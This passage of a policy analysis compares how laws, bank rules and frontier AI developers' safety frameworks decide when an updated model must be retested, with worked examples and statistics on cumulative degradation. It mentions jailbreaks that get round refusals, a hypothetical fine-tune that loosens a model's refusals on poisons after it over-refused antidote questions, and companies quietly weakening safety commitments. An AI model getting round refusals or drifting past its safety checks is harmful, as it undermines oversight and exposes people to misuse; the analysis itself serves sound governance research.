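Schnurr uses several invented cases to find where the definition becomes uncertain. In the main hiring case, a retailer buys a system to rank outside applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then starts using it for internal promotions, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. If the first assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely to count as a substantial modification.

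Four variants are less clear:

- The retailer uses the unchanged system for all its vacancies, so it affects more people.
- The personnel department periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, and performance shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- The department changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off, using controls that the vendor supplied.
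- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one, which significantly changes its accuracy.

The second variant is ordinary scheduled retraining, and the Act gives no figure for how much of a shift is too much. Under Article 25, a customer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system, so the retailer might take on the vendor's legal duties by running a retraining script every January. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, specifies what help the original provider then owes, including technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

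The hospital case is harder because each update may be acceptable on its own. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and System C uses it to set alarm limits on the ward. System A's provider recalibrates its model on more recent data from more patients, under a plan it declared beforehand, and the estimates for elderly patients become more accurate. Considered alone, the update is probably not substantial. But the providers of B and C validated their systems with the old estimates. If many patients move from the high-risk class to a lower one, C, though unchanged, will apply looser alarm limits to them and may warn nurses later than before.

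A conformity assessment of each system on its own would miss this. A's plan could address it by including tests with the systems that use A's output, but A's provider may not know which systems those are. Schnurr found nothing in the Act that directly requires a customer that modifies a system to notify the original provider, and writes that the Act contains little on how companies should tell one another about modifications.

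Schnurr wants the Commission to publish criteria, examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial and, where feasible, numerical thresholds. Schnurr would generally keep routine updates outside the regime, possibly with a periodic check on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave the project support or input, and all three would benefit from a lenient rule for routine updates. The periodic check would make the rule stricter, and it targets the same gradual loss that FDA addresses by having companies compare each new version with the original device.

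### Dates, older systems and missing guidelines

None of this binds the hiring vendor yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The amending regulation does not change the definition of substantial modification, Article 20 or the rule in Article 43(4).

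If a system goes on sale before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only once it undergoes "significant changes" in its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Retraining a model with the same script arguably leaves the design unchanged, but switching to a new model architecture would change it. Vendors of older systems therefore have a reason to keep retraining them and put off deeper improvements, which could make the full set of high-risk rules apply.

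The Commission plans to issue guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr described them in June 2026 as still to come, and they do not seem to have appeared by late November. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) reported on a draft template for assessing effects on fundamental rights but did not mention the guidelines. The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* deal with the earlier step of deciding whether a system is high-risk.

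### European banks: the effect on capital

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that they can absorb losses. Large European banks may calculate part of this requirement with their own models if a supervisor permits it. One such model might estimate how likely each mortgage borrower is to default. A formula uses these estimates to calculate the *risk-weighted exposure amount*, in which risky loans count for more than safe ones, and the capital requirement is a percentage of the total. If a new version of the model rates borrowers as safer, the requirement falls and the bank saves money.

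Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014 sorts changes to these credit-risk models into three classes. A change can be classified by its kind, using lists in the regulation, or by its measured effect.

| Class | Effect on risk-weighted exposure | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Falls by at least 1.5% across the whole group, or by at least 15% for the loans the model covers | Get the supervisor's permission first |
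| Notify beforehand | Falls by at least 5% for the loans the model covers | Tell the supervisor two months before the change |
| Other | Anything smaller, or an increase | Tell the supervisor afterwards, at least once a year |

A new definition of default is always material, however small its effect. To calculate the percentages, the bank compares the old and new versions on the same loans at the same date. Suppose its total risk-weighted exposure is €100 billion, of which the mortgage model accounts for €8 billion. If a new version lowers the €8 billion to €7.4 billion, a cut of 7.5%, the bank must give two months' notice. If the figure falls to €6.7 billion, a cut of about 16%, the bank needs permission. For a model that accounts for €40 billion, a 4% cut would require permission, because €1.6 billion is 1.6% of the group's total.

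The regulation forbids banks from splitting one change into several smaller ones to stay under a threshold, and when in doubt they must choose the stricter class. The ban on splitting is narrower than Schnurr's proposed check on accumulated updates because it does not cover a series of separate changes. The EU's 2024 revision of its bank capital law calls for new technical standards on model changes, so the 2014 percentages may change.

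Ordinary refitting is largely outside this scheme. According to a recital, the supervisor's permission covers a bank's methods, processes, controls, data collection and computer systems. Continually aligning a model with new data using those approved methods is therefore not a change the regulation covers. The bank rules thus also distinguish updates that follow a procedure settled beforehand from changes to the procedure itself, and the percentages matter mostly for the latter.

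Only decreases count towards the thresholds, because the supervisor mainly worries about banks holding too little capital. This focus on capital also makes urgent repairs easier to manage, because a bank that finds its model understating risk can hold extra capital while it prepares the repair and waits for any permission it needs. A hospital whose software misses bleeds has no equivalent way to cover the error while it waits for a repair.

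### The UK and the US: validation by the bank itself

The capital rules leave out most of a bank's models, including those that detect fraud. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, sets out principles for managing the risk of all kinds of models. It is aimed at banks with permission to use internal models to calculate capital requirements. Under these principles, a bank ranks its models by risk, validates them independently of the people who built them, and monitors their performance.

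SS1/23 also covers models that recalibrate themselves as new data arrive. It sets no percentage like those in the EU regulation, and the regulator does not approve each adjustment. The bank validates and monitors self-recalibration itself, with more effort for riskier models. In practice, the validators can approve only the rule by which the model adjusts itself and the range within which its parameters may move. The bank also needs to set a point at which a series of small adjustments counts as a changed model, which then goes back to the validators.

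The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, gives American banks still more freedom. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued it in April to replace guidance from 2011. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

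SR 26-2 has no classes of model change and no numerical thresholds. Banks usually validate a model before first using it. The timing and depth of later validation depend partly on how often and how extensively the bank changes the model. Monitoring compares the model's outputs with actual outcomes. If results stay outside the bank's own limits, the bank considers whether to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. It may also apply an *overlay*, a correction to the output that leaves the model unchanged. The 2011 guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year, while SR 26-2 leaves the interval to the bank.

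The guidance also explicitly allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete when there is an urgent business need. The bank should then pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them, and apply controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The overnight fraud fix from the opening example could go live on these terms. The bank might apply the new version only to payments that resemble the new fraud and keep the old version for everything else until the validators finish.

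This resembles an emergency change in ordinary IT management. Neither FDA's rules nor the AI Act has an equivalent for a model's parameters. Allowing such changes is easier to justify for fraud detection than for medicine, because a bank can refund a customer whose payment it wrongly blocked. It is harder to justify for decisions such as refusing a mortgage, but the guidance does not distinguish these from fraud detection beyond its general advice to match effort to risk.

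SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because the Federal Reserve considers them too new and fast-changing. Banks should still choose suitable controls for them under their general risk management. The guidance covers a small statistical model that predicts overdrafts, for example, but not how to validate a replacement language model for a bank's customer chatbot.

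### Was the change foreseen, and how large is its effect?

Both kinds of test can apply to a single European model. The AI Act does not treat a model as high-risk if a bank uses it only to calculate capital. But many banks also use the same ratings to decide who gets a loan, which is a high-risk use when the borrowers are individuals. The table applies both sets of rules to such a model, assuming that none of the changes is on the capital regulation's lists.

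| Change | AI Act | EU capital rules |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly refit by the approved method, described in the conformity assessment | Not substantial | Ongoing alignment, not covered |
| Unplanned fine-tuning that corrects scores for self-employed applicants; exposure for these loans falls by 0.5% | Possibly substantial | Report afterwards |
| Unplanned fine-tuning that rejects more women; exposure rises by 1% | Very probably substantial | Report afterwards |
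| Unplanned change of model inputs; exposure falls by 16% | Substantial if it affects compliance | Permission first |

The main weakness of sorting changes by effect, as the third row shows, is that the result depends on which effect the regulator chose to measure. Risk-weighted exposure is a total, so increases and decreases can also cancel out. If a new version lowers the figure by 10% for one half of a portfolio and raises it by 10% for the other half, the total stays the same, even though every borrower's rating may have changed. A regulator could reduce the problem by setting thresholds for several groups and several measures, but this would cause more false alarms.

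Sorting changes by foresight avoids having to pick a measure, but the result depends on the quality of the plan. A careful provider that lists three specific changes may need a new assessment for a fourth, which a careless provider with a vague plan could make without one. A company can also tell before it starts an update whether its plan covers it, but can measure the effect only after training the new version. A bank making a reactive fix may therefore not know until the work is finished whether it can release the model now, in two months or after a supervisor's decision.

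The two tests have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine a plan that limits what engineers may do with a measured limit on how far the results may move. Thresholds like those Schnurr suggests would bring the AI Act closer to this. They would work for the hiring model, which has a defined task and a first assessment to compare against. Schnurr points out that general-purpose systems usually lack such an assessment, and the EU has separate duties for the developers of the models inside them. When one of those developers updates a model that millions of people use for unrelated tasks, there is no approved purpose or single figure like risk-weighted exposure to compare the update against.

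## Frontier AI developers: when company policies and laws require a model to be tested again

A *frontier* model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody can test every use of such a model, so developers concentrate on a few ways it could contribute to a catastrophe, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. Twelve developers have published *safety frameworks* about these risks, most of them since an international summit in Seoul in 2024. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), each framework sets capability thresholds, commits the developer to tests that show whether a model has crossed one, and names a consequence if it has.

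Companies wrote these documents mainly with new models in mind. A developer that fine-tunes a released model has to decide whether the result is a new model that needs new tests or is still covered by the original ones.

### Anthropic's first triggers: a multiple and a calendar

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy committed the company to testing for dangerous capabilities both after every fourfold rise in "effective compute" and every three months.

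Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. *Effective compute* also takes account of better algorithms. As Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines it, an increase of $K$ in effective compute is an improvement in performance equal to what the company would get by training the baseline model with $K$ times the compute. Suppose a coding score rises by $b$ points each time the company doubles the compute behind its baseline design. A new model that scores $\Delta$ points higher then has

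$$K = 2^{\Delta / b}$$

times the baseline's effective compute. If a doubling is worth 3 points and the new model scores 6 points more, $K$ is 4 and the tests are due. The company might have spent only twice the compute and got the rest from a better training method.

Anthropic planned to track this figure during *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. It could not convert fine-tuning and other later improvements into the same units, so it counted those in months.

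In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the period. A model now needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model assessed this way, which meant either four times the effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The six months were calendar time, however much fine-tuning the company had done. The improvements included better prompting and software tools, so a model could come due for testing even if its parameters had not changed.

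A single fine-tune was unlikely to trigger further testing under this scheme. Anthropic could run a preliminary check on an existing model, but a model below both thresholds needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, decided otherwise.

The comprehensive tests were also unsuited to detecting a change in what a model refuses to do. Anthropic ran them on versions without safety training because it assumed that attackers might get round the refusals or steal the model. This is a sensible way to measure a model's capabilities, but an update that changes only what the model refuses to do should leave the results unchanged.

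Refusals mattered in a separate assessment of safeguards for models that needed stronger protections, called ASL-3. Anthropic had to re-approve those safeguards at least once a year. It also had to show that it could find and fix *jailbreaks*, prompts that get round a model's refusals, quickly enough to prevent serious harm. However, it did not specify tests that a repaired model had to pass before release.

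### Risk Reports every three to six months

Anthropic dropped both triggers in February 2026. Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company instead publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months, covering its models' capabilities, its safeguards and its view of the remaining risk. Several revisions followed. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

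A report under version 3.4 covers every model publicly available on a "coverage date", which can be up to 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of an individual model in two situations. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already publicly analysed. The second is when it determines that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has publicly analysed. In the second case, it has 30 days to publish.

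Fine-tuning a released model is not on this list, so nothing is due when the fine-tuned version goes live unless it is significantly more capable. The next Risk Report will cover that version, because each report covers every public model. Anthropic must also report noteworthy changes to the safeguards described in an earlier report, generally in the next one. It should make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise risk.

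Almost seven months can pass after a fine-tuned version is released before Anthropic has to mention it in a report. Suppose a report has a coverage date of 1 March and appears on 31 March. If Anthropic releases a fine-tuned version on 2 March, it need not mention that version until the next report, which could come out at the end of September.

The policy also does not state how recent the evaluations in a report must be, or whether a fine-tuned version needs its own evaluations. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), the chapter on misalignment (models acting on goals their developers did not intend) is more than 60 pages long, and the section on models other than the two main ones is about one page. A patched version of an older model would probably get a sentence or two.

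The comparison that triggers an analysis between Risk Reports has also changed. Suppose a January report covers model A. In March, Anthropic releases the much more capable model B and analyses its risks in a *system card*, the document that accompanies a new model and describes its tests. In April it releases model C, which is slightly better than B. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would have had to discuss C, because new models were compared with those in the latest Risk Report. Under version 3.4 it doesn't, because it has already analysed B. A series of small improvements can still trigger an analysis, because the baseline changes only when Anthropic publishes one.

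### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 version instead lists the kinds of release it covers. The list includes every new frontier model for outside use. It also includes changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if they mean that the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Incremental updates are covered only if they bring "unexpectedly significant" gains in capability.

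OpenAI has to run some tests to know whether a gain is unexpectedly large, and it could use the lighter tier of testing in its framework. This tier, called "scalable evaluations", consists of automated tests that estimate whether a model is near a threshold. "Deep dives" are slower, more expensive investigations, for example with outside experts, that check what the automated tests found.

A footnote goes further and, according to Zhu, ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model fine-tuned, distilled or quantised from one below the "High" capability threshold. Distilling a model means training a smaller one on its outputs, and quantising it means storing its parameters less precisely. The footnote is reasonable if fine-tuning adds little capability, but it does not cover models already at High, which rely partly on refusals to keep the risk acceptable.

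These rules may change. In August, Constantin reported that OpenAI was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under the September 2025 version, the company assesses the risks of a new frontier model before its first external release, and repeats the assessment for later versions that have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. An update that only changes what the model refuses would seem to need no new assessment. The company revised the framework again in April 2026, and Zhu found that most of the changes strengthened or added commitments.

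All three companies thus began with a number and replaced it with a judgement about capability, although Anthropic kept a calendar for its reports.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including any they later use to fine-tune it. These developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

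Legislators did not define "substantially modified". Large developers have to explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a model meets that description, so each company in effect sets its own threshold. A developer could define the term so narrowly that hardly any update qualifies. Schnurr has a similar worry about the EU's high-risk rules, under which providers could define their plans too broadly.

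A written definition at least binds the company that wrote it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that promised to retest after every fine-tune would take on a legal risk that it could avoid with a vague promise.

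SB 53 is also mainly a disclosure law. It requires the developer to summarise the assessments it made under its framework, but no official decides which tests those assessments should have included.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, and its duties for new and substantially modified models appear to apply in much the same circumstances.

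### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are presumed to include any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Developers can show they comply by signing a Code of Practice. For each such model, signatories give the EU's AI Office a *Model Report* that sets out the evaluations, the safeguards and the reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

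A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" those reasons. One of the Code's examples is further training after release that materially changes a model's capabilities or *propensities* (its tendencies to behave in certain ways). If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the full risk assessment and the updated report before putting the new version on the market.

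Developers also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed. They run lighter evaluations at trigger points that they set in their own frameworks. These points can depend on time, compute or a new stage of development.

People outside the company can also fine-tune a model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, an outside modifier counts as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The developer's own later work counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer's duties continue.

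### One weekend fine-tune under every rule

Suppose a developer trained a model with $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations and considers it capable of helping with chemical weapons unless safeguards prevent it. On a Friday, a poison-control service reports that the model has started refusing questions about antidote doses. Over the weekend, engineers fine-tune the model on 20,000 examples of about 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) each, in which it answers medical questions about toxins. The developer deploys the patched model on Monday.

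A common estimate of training compute is $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters in use and $D$ the number of tokens. With 200 billion parameters and 20 million tokens, the weekend's work took

$$6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times (2 \times 10^{7}) = 2.4 \times 10^{19}$$

operations, less than a ten-millionth of the original training. The model knows no more chemistry than it did on Friday. It is more willing to discuss poisons, though, and the engineers cannot be sure that the new willingness stops at antidotes.

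| Rule | Effect of the weekend fine-tune |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | No immediate tests; the next three-monthly tests would come after it |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | No immediate tests; counts towards the six months |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No immediate analysis; the next Risk Report covers the model and any noteworthy change in safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | New assessment only if the old reports no longer reasonably apply |
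| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | None, unless the model gains capability or performs materially better |
| California's SB 53 | A published report by Monday if the developer's own definition covers the change |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Apparently as in California |
| EU Code of Practice | Full assessment and updated Model Report before Monday if the change materially undermines the case for acceptable risk |
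| Commission's threshold for outside modifiers | None; it would take about four million times as much compute |

The Code comes closest to requiring new tests for this update, because it covers changes in a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities. But much depends on how "materially" is interpreted. The developer could argue that separate filters still block dangerous requests, so a small change in the model's own refusals does not materially weaken the overall safety case. This may be correct. Anthropic, for example, lists classifiers that screen conversations among its main protections against chemical and biological misuse. But to confirm it, the developer would need to test the patched model together with the filters, which is the testing it would be arguing it could skip.

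The update falls far below the compute thresholds. These thresholds are a reasonable way to decide who is a frontier developer, since training compute roughly indicates how capable a model might be, but they are almost useless for measuring how much an update has changed a model's behaviour. Even if the poison-control service had itself fine-tuned the model and removed every refusal, it would not have become a provider under the guidelines.

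The regular testing schedule in Anthropic's older policy would at least have required a test eventually, but of the model without its safety training. That test would have confirmed that the model still had as much knowledge of chemistry as before.

If a rule does require a full assessment before release, the developer could meanwhile send the poison-control service's questions to an earlier version that answered them, or give the service access under separate terms with closer monitoring. Anthropic's 2025 policy listed similar temporary measures for the opposite problem, a model without adequate safeguards, such as blocking some responses and switching to a less capable model in one subject area.

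### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues, who work on AI risk management at the organisation SaferAI, graded all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice among its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%. The criteria for continuous monitoring, such as checking results against preset thresholds, come under "risk treatment", where the median was 21% and a company matching the best practices would again have scored 54%. Most companies could therefore promise considerably more without going beyond what some competitor has already promised.

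The scores measure what companies wrote in their frameworks. A developer gets no credit for testing every fine-tune if its framework doesn't mention this, and it loses no points for skipping regular tests that it promised. Checking whether published tests match the models customers use requires other records.

Stelling and colleagues also noticed that some commitments had weakened between versions, and that outsiders could not easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. To measure this, Zhu collected every retrievable public version of the twelve frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies. For each change that altered what the company had to do, Zhu checked whether a reader would have learned of it from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post.

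Eight of the pairs came with such an account and contained 392 material changes. The accounts did not identify 252 of these changes (64%) clearly enough for a reader to know what had changed and in which direction. They gave no useful hint of 118 (30% of all changes) and only partly described the other 134 of these, for example in a changelog entry that a group of requirements had become "less prescriptive". The accounts gave no useful hint of 18% of changes to the triggers and thresholds for testing, the lowest rate of any category, but still did not clearly identify 60% of them.

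Of the 306 changes to existing commitments in all twelve pairs, 75% weakened, removed or moved the commitment out of the framework. Several of them concern how often companies look again at a model or at their own rules:

- **Anthropic** removed the trigger of a fourfold rise in effective compute in February 2026. Its announcement gave the new rhythm of Risk Reports but did not mention that the old trigger had gone.
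- **Naver**, a South Korean company, had a goal of evaluating its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. In 2026 it replaced this with assessments before launch and evaluations afterwards, and a press release announced the replacement.
- **Microsoft** had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It changed this to at least every twelve, and its changelog described the change as "adjusting" the schedule to match regulatory obligations.

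Whether Anthropic's change counts as a weakening depends on the coding rules. Anthropic replaced a six-month clock with reports every three to six months, which is stricter, but it also dropped a number that outsiders could have cited against it. Zhu's rules count a commitment as weakened if it becomes stricter in some ways and weaker in others. Leaving out all 54 of these mixed changes lowers the share of weakenings from 75% to 70%, so the overall direction does not depend on them.

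The finding that companies say less about weakenings than about strengthenings is less certain. On the stricter measure, accounts failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. But when Zhu counted only changes that the accounts didn't mention at all, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. Companies seem to mention both kinds of change about equally often but to be vaguer about the direction when the change is a weakening.

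The method also calls for caution because a language model did the first round of coding and Zhu decided the disputed cases, with no independent human coder. A second look at those cases lowered the rate of complete silence from 53% to 30%, but the stricter figure only from 67% to 64%. The 64% therefore looks fairly robust, but the 30% depends a good deal on how generously one reads a vague changelog.

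### Judgement or fixed intervals?

Anthropic's main argument against short fixed intervals comes from its own experience. Anthropic (2026) reported in its online version history that, during the policy's first year, it completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It said the extra days let staff draw out more of the model's capabilities and improved the results. The three-month deadline had led teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. The company doubled the interval to six months because missing a dangerous capability in a rushed test is worse than finding it late.

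Anthropic gave a related reason for moving away from pre-specified tests in 2024. It said its most accurate tests changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve each one beforehand, and that a fixed list might miss a new kind of risk. Instead, it would use the best tests available at the time to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. This is the reverse of the FDA's approach, but with good reason, because the developer of a general-purpose model is partly looking for dangers that nobody has described yet.

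In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, on balance prefers that a company be honest about its constraints rather than make commitments it won't follow. But GovAI is concerned that other developers will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

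The critics' best reply is that compliance is harder to check without a fixed deadline. Anthropic could report being three days late because its policy set a numerical deadline. Lateness can't be measured that way when a test falls due only once the company decides a model is "significantly more capable", and a developer under commercial pressure has a strong incentive to decide that it isn't. Stelling and colleagues argue that, in frameworks generally, vague commitments make it hard to establish whether a company has kept them. The dates of Risk Reports remain easy to check, but a report published on time can contain old tests.

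For the weekend fine-tune, neither side's preferred trigger works well. A three-month schedule would have let the patched model run for weeks before anyone had to test it, and a trigger based on judgements about capability would not have required a test at all. Tying some tests to the update itself would work better. Before any new version goes live, the developer could run two automated sets of prompts, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer, with written pass marks for both. On 2,000 prompts that the model should refuse, a rise in wrong answers from 20 to 40 would be hard to attribute to chance, and the tests would take hours at most. Thorough investigations could still follow a fixed schedule or depend on judgement, and Anthropic's argument about rushed testing applies to these.

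Developers could renew part of the prompt set at each round and keep the rest private from the people doing the fine-tuning, as FDA recommends for test data. This could answer objections that a fixed set will become outdated or that engineers will end up training towards it. Many developers probably run something similar on each release already, so writing it into their frameworks would add little work for them, but in California they could then be fined for skipping the test.

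## Statistical theory: what repeated updates do to the evidence for safety

Passing tests before every release does not show that a model's hundredth version is as good as its first. Most tests tolerate a small loss, and these losses add up over many updates. Any test can also pass a bad model by chance, and over many tests this becomes likely. Statisticians have worked out how fast both problems grow and what it takes to control them.

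### Small permitted losses

A test of an update often asks whether the new version is worse than the old one by more than a set amount, called the *non-inferiority margin*. If $m(f)$ is the sensitivity of model $f$ and $\epsilon$ is the margin, a new version $f'$ is acceptable when

$$m(f') \geq m(f) - \epsilon$$

Developers need a margin because no finite test can show that two models are exactly equal.

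Suppose the bleeding detector starts with a sensitivity of 90% and the margin is two points. If the company compares each version only with the one before, ten updates can lower the sensitivity to 70% without breaking the rule. That is the worst case, since a test with a 5% error rate would rarely pass a model that was a full two points worse. But with a large enough test set, the test would nearly always pass a model that was one point worse, and ten such updates would still lower the sensitivity to 80%.

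Drug researchers call this gradual loss *bio-creep*. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software. A manufacturer proposes a new model at every step. To be acceptable, the model may be at most five points worse on sensitivity or specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears), and it must be better on at least one of them. The study compared six approval policies:

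- **Fixed** keeps the first model forever.
- **Blind** approves every proposal.
- **Reset** compares each proposal with the last approved model.
- **Baseline** compares each proposal with the original model.
- **BAC** and **BABR** compare each proposal with all the models approved so far and also limit errors over time.

The table gives sensitivity in three of the simulations. In the first, the proposals slowly get worse. In the second, they improve for 15 steps and then alternate between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. In the third, the manufacturer retrains the same kind of model on a growing set of data.

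| Policy | Slow decline: final model | Decline and improvement: final model | Growing data: average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 |
| Blind | No better than chance | 0.711 | 0.922 |
| Reset | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 |
| Baseline | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 |
| BAC | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 |
| BABR | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.825 |

Under Reset, sensitivity and specificity each fell by about seven points in the first simulation. Each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, so it could pass as an improvement. After two such updates in alternating directions, both measures were lower than before. Baseline avoided this decline, but in the second simulation it let the manufacturer replace a good model with a much worse one that still beat the original. FDA's comparison of each update with both the original and the last modified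 version is meant to prevent these two failures.

BAC stands for "bad approval count". An approval is bad if the new model is unacceptable compared with any model approved earlier. The policy uses an error allowance to keep the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 consecutive steps at or below 0.2. Each new proposal uses part of the allowance, and the manufacturer gets that part back once the tests are more than 15 steps old. BABR instead limits the ratio of bad approvals to proven improvements, so a manufacturer gets extra allowance by showing that a model is clearly better.

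When the proposals were mostly good, these controls delayed improvements. In the third simulation, every policy except Fixed ended with a sensitivity of at least 0.95, but Blind reached that level sooner, so patients would have had a better model in the meantime. An approval policy therefore has to suit the manufacturer, since Blind was the best choice for one that only ever improved its model and the worst for one whose proposals got steadily worse.

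The error limits also assume a constant population. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues, performance rose and fell over time, so models that were worse on average sometimes looked better. Average sensitivity was 0.687 under BAC, compared with 0.712 when the first model was left in place. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) likewise notes that standard methods for controlling errors over a series of tests work only if the data distribution stays constant. This condition is hard to meet because drift is the usual reason for updating. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could review the whole system every couple of years, with an automated policy handling the updates in between.

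### How errors add up over many tests

Bio-creep can happen even if every test gives the right answer, but tests also make mistakes. If a test wrongly passes a bad model with probability $\eta$, and a developer submits $G$ bad models to independent tests, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - (1 - \eta)^G$$

With $\eta = 5\%$ and $G = 20$, this is 64% if all twenty models are bad. If only five were bad, the chance would be about 23%, which is still high for a system that people rely on for years.

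The usual remedy is to set one error allowance for the model's whole life and divide it into shrinking shares, one for each update. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) gives update number $r$ a share proportional to $1/r^2$, because these shares have a finite sum however many updates follow. If the total allowance is 5%, the first update gets about 3%, the second 0.76%, the third 0.34% and the twelfth only 0.02%. With a smaller share, a test needs more cases. To have the same 80% chance of passing a given good model, the twelfth test would need about three times as many cases as a single test at the 5% level.

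Sun and colleagues prove that this limits the chance of ever deploying a bad version, regardless of who proposes the updates or why. The developer must freeze each version before generating its test data, so that nobody can fit the model to the test. They tried the method on a software agent that judges whether a test drug delivers its active substance in the same way as a reference drug. In each of 20 runs, a language model proposed one change to the agent in each of ten rounds. When they deployed every change unchecked, the rate of false claims of equivalence reached 9.8%, against a target of 5%. With their method it never went above 4.5%, and the final agent had 82% of the statistical power it would have had if someone had known which updates were sound.

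Most of those changes were to settings and decision rules, but the proof applies to any kind of change. It requires an unlimited supply of new test data, which the researchers got by simulating drug studies. The guarantee covers only the kinds of study they simulated. A hospital cannot simulate new patients with bleeding in the same way.

Strict gates can also block useful updates. In *When Validation Stops Learning*, Ma and Wu (2026) tested updates to a simulated robot that pushes objects, with 2,000 test episodes at each stage. A gate based on wide confidence ranges approved none of the updates. Comparing the old and new versions on the same episodes is more efficient, because only the episodes where they differ matter. A gate that did this approved 31.6% of the updates. Even so, a robot that accepted every update while rehearsing its old tasks learned better than one with a gate.

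### Reusing a test set

Most developers cannot collect new test data for every update, so they reuse the same test set. In a worked example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a developer compares 50 candidate models on the same 200 cases and picks the one with the highest score, 92%. That model scores 86% on 200 cases the developer had not used before.

Chance can explain a gap of that size. If all 50 models were really 86% accurate, the standard error on 200 cases would be about 2.5 points. The best of 50 independent scores is typically about 2.25 standard errors, or 5.5 points, above the average, so the developer has mostly selected for luck.

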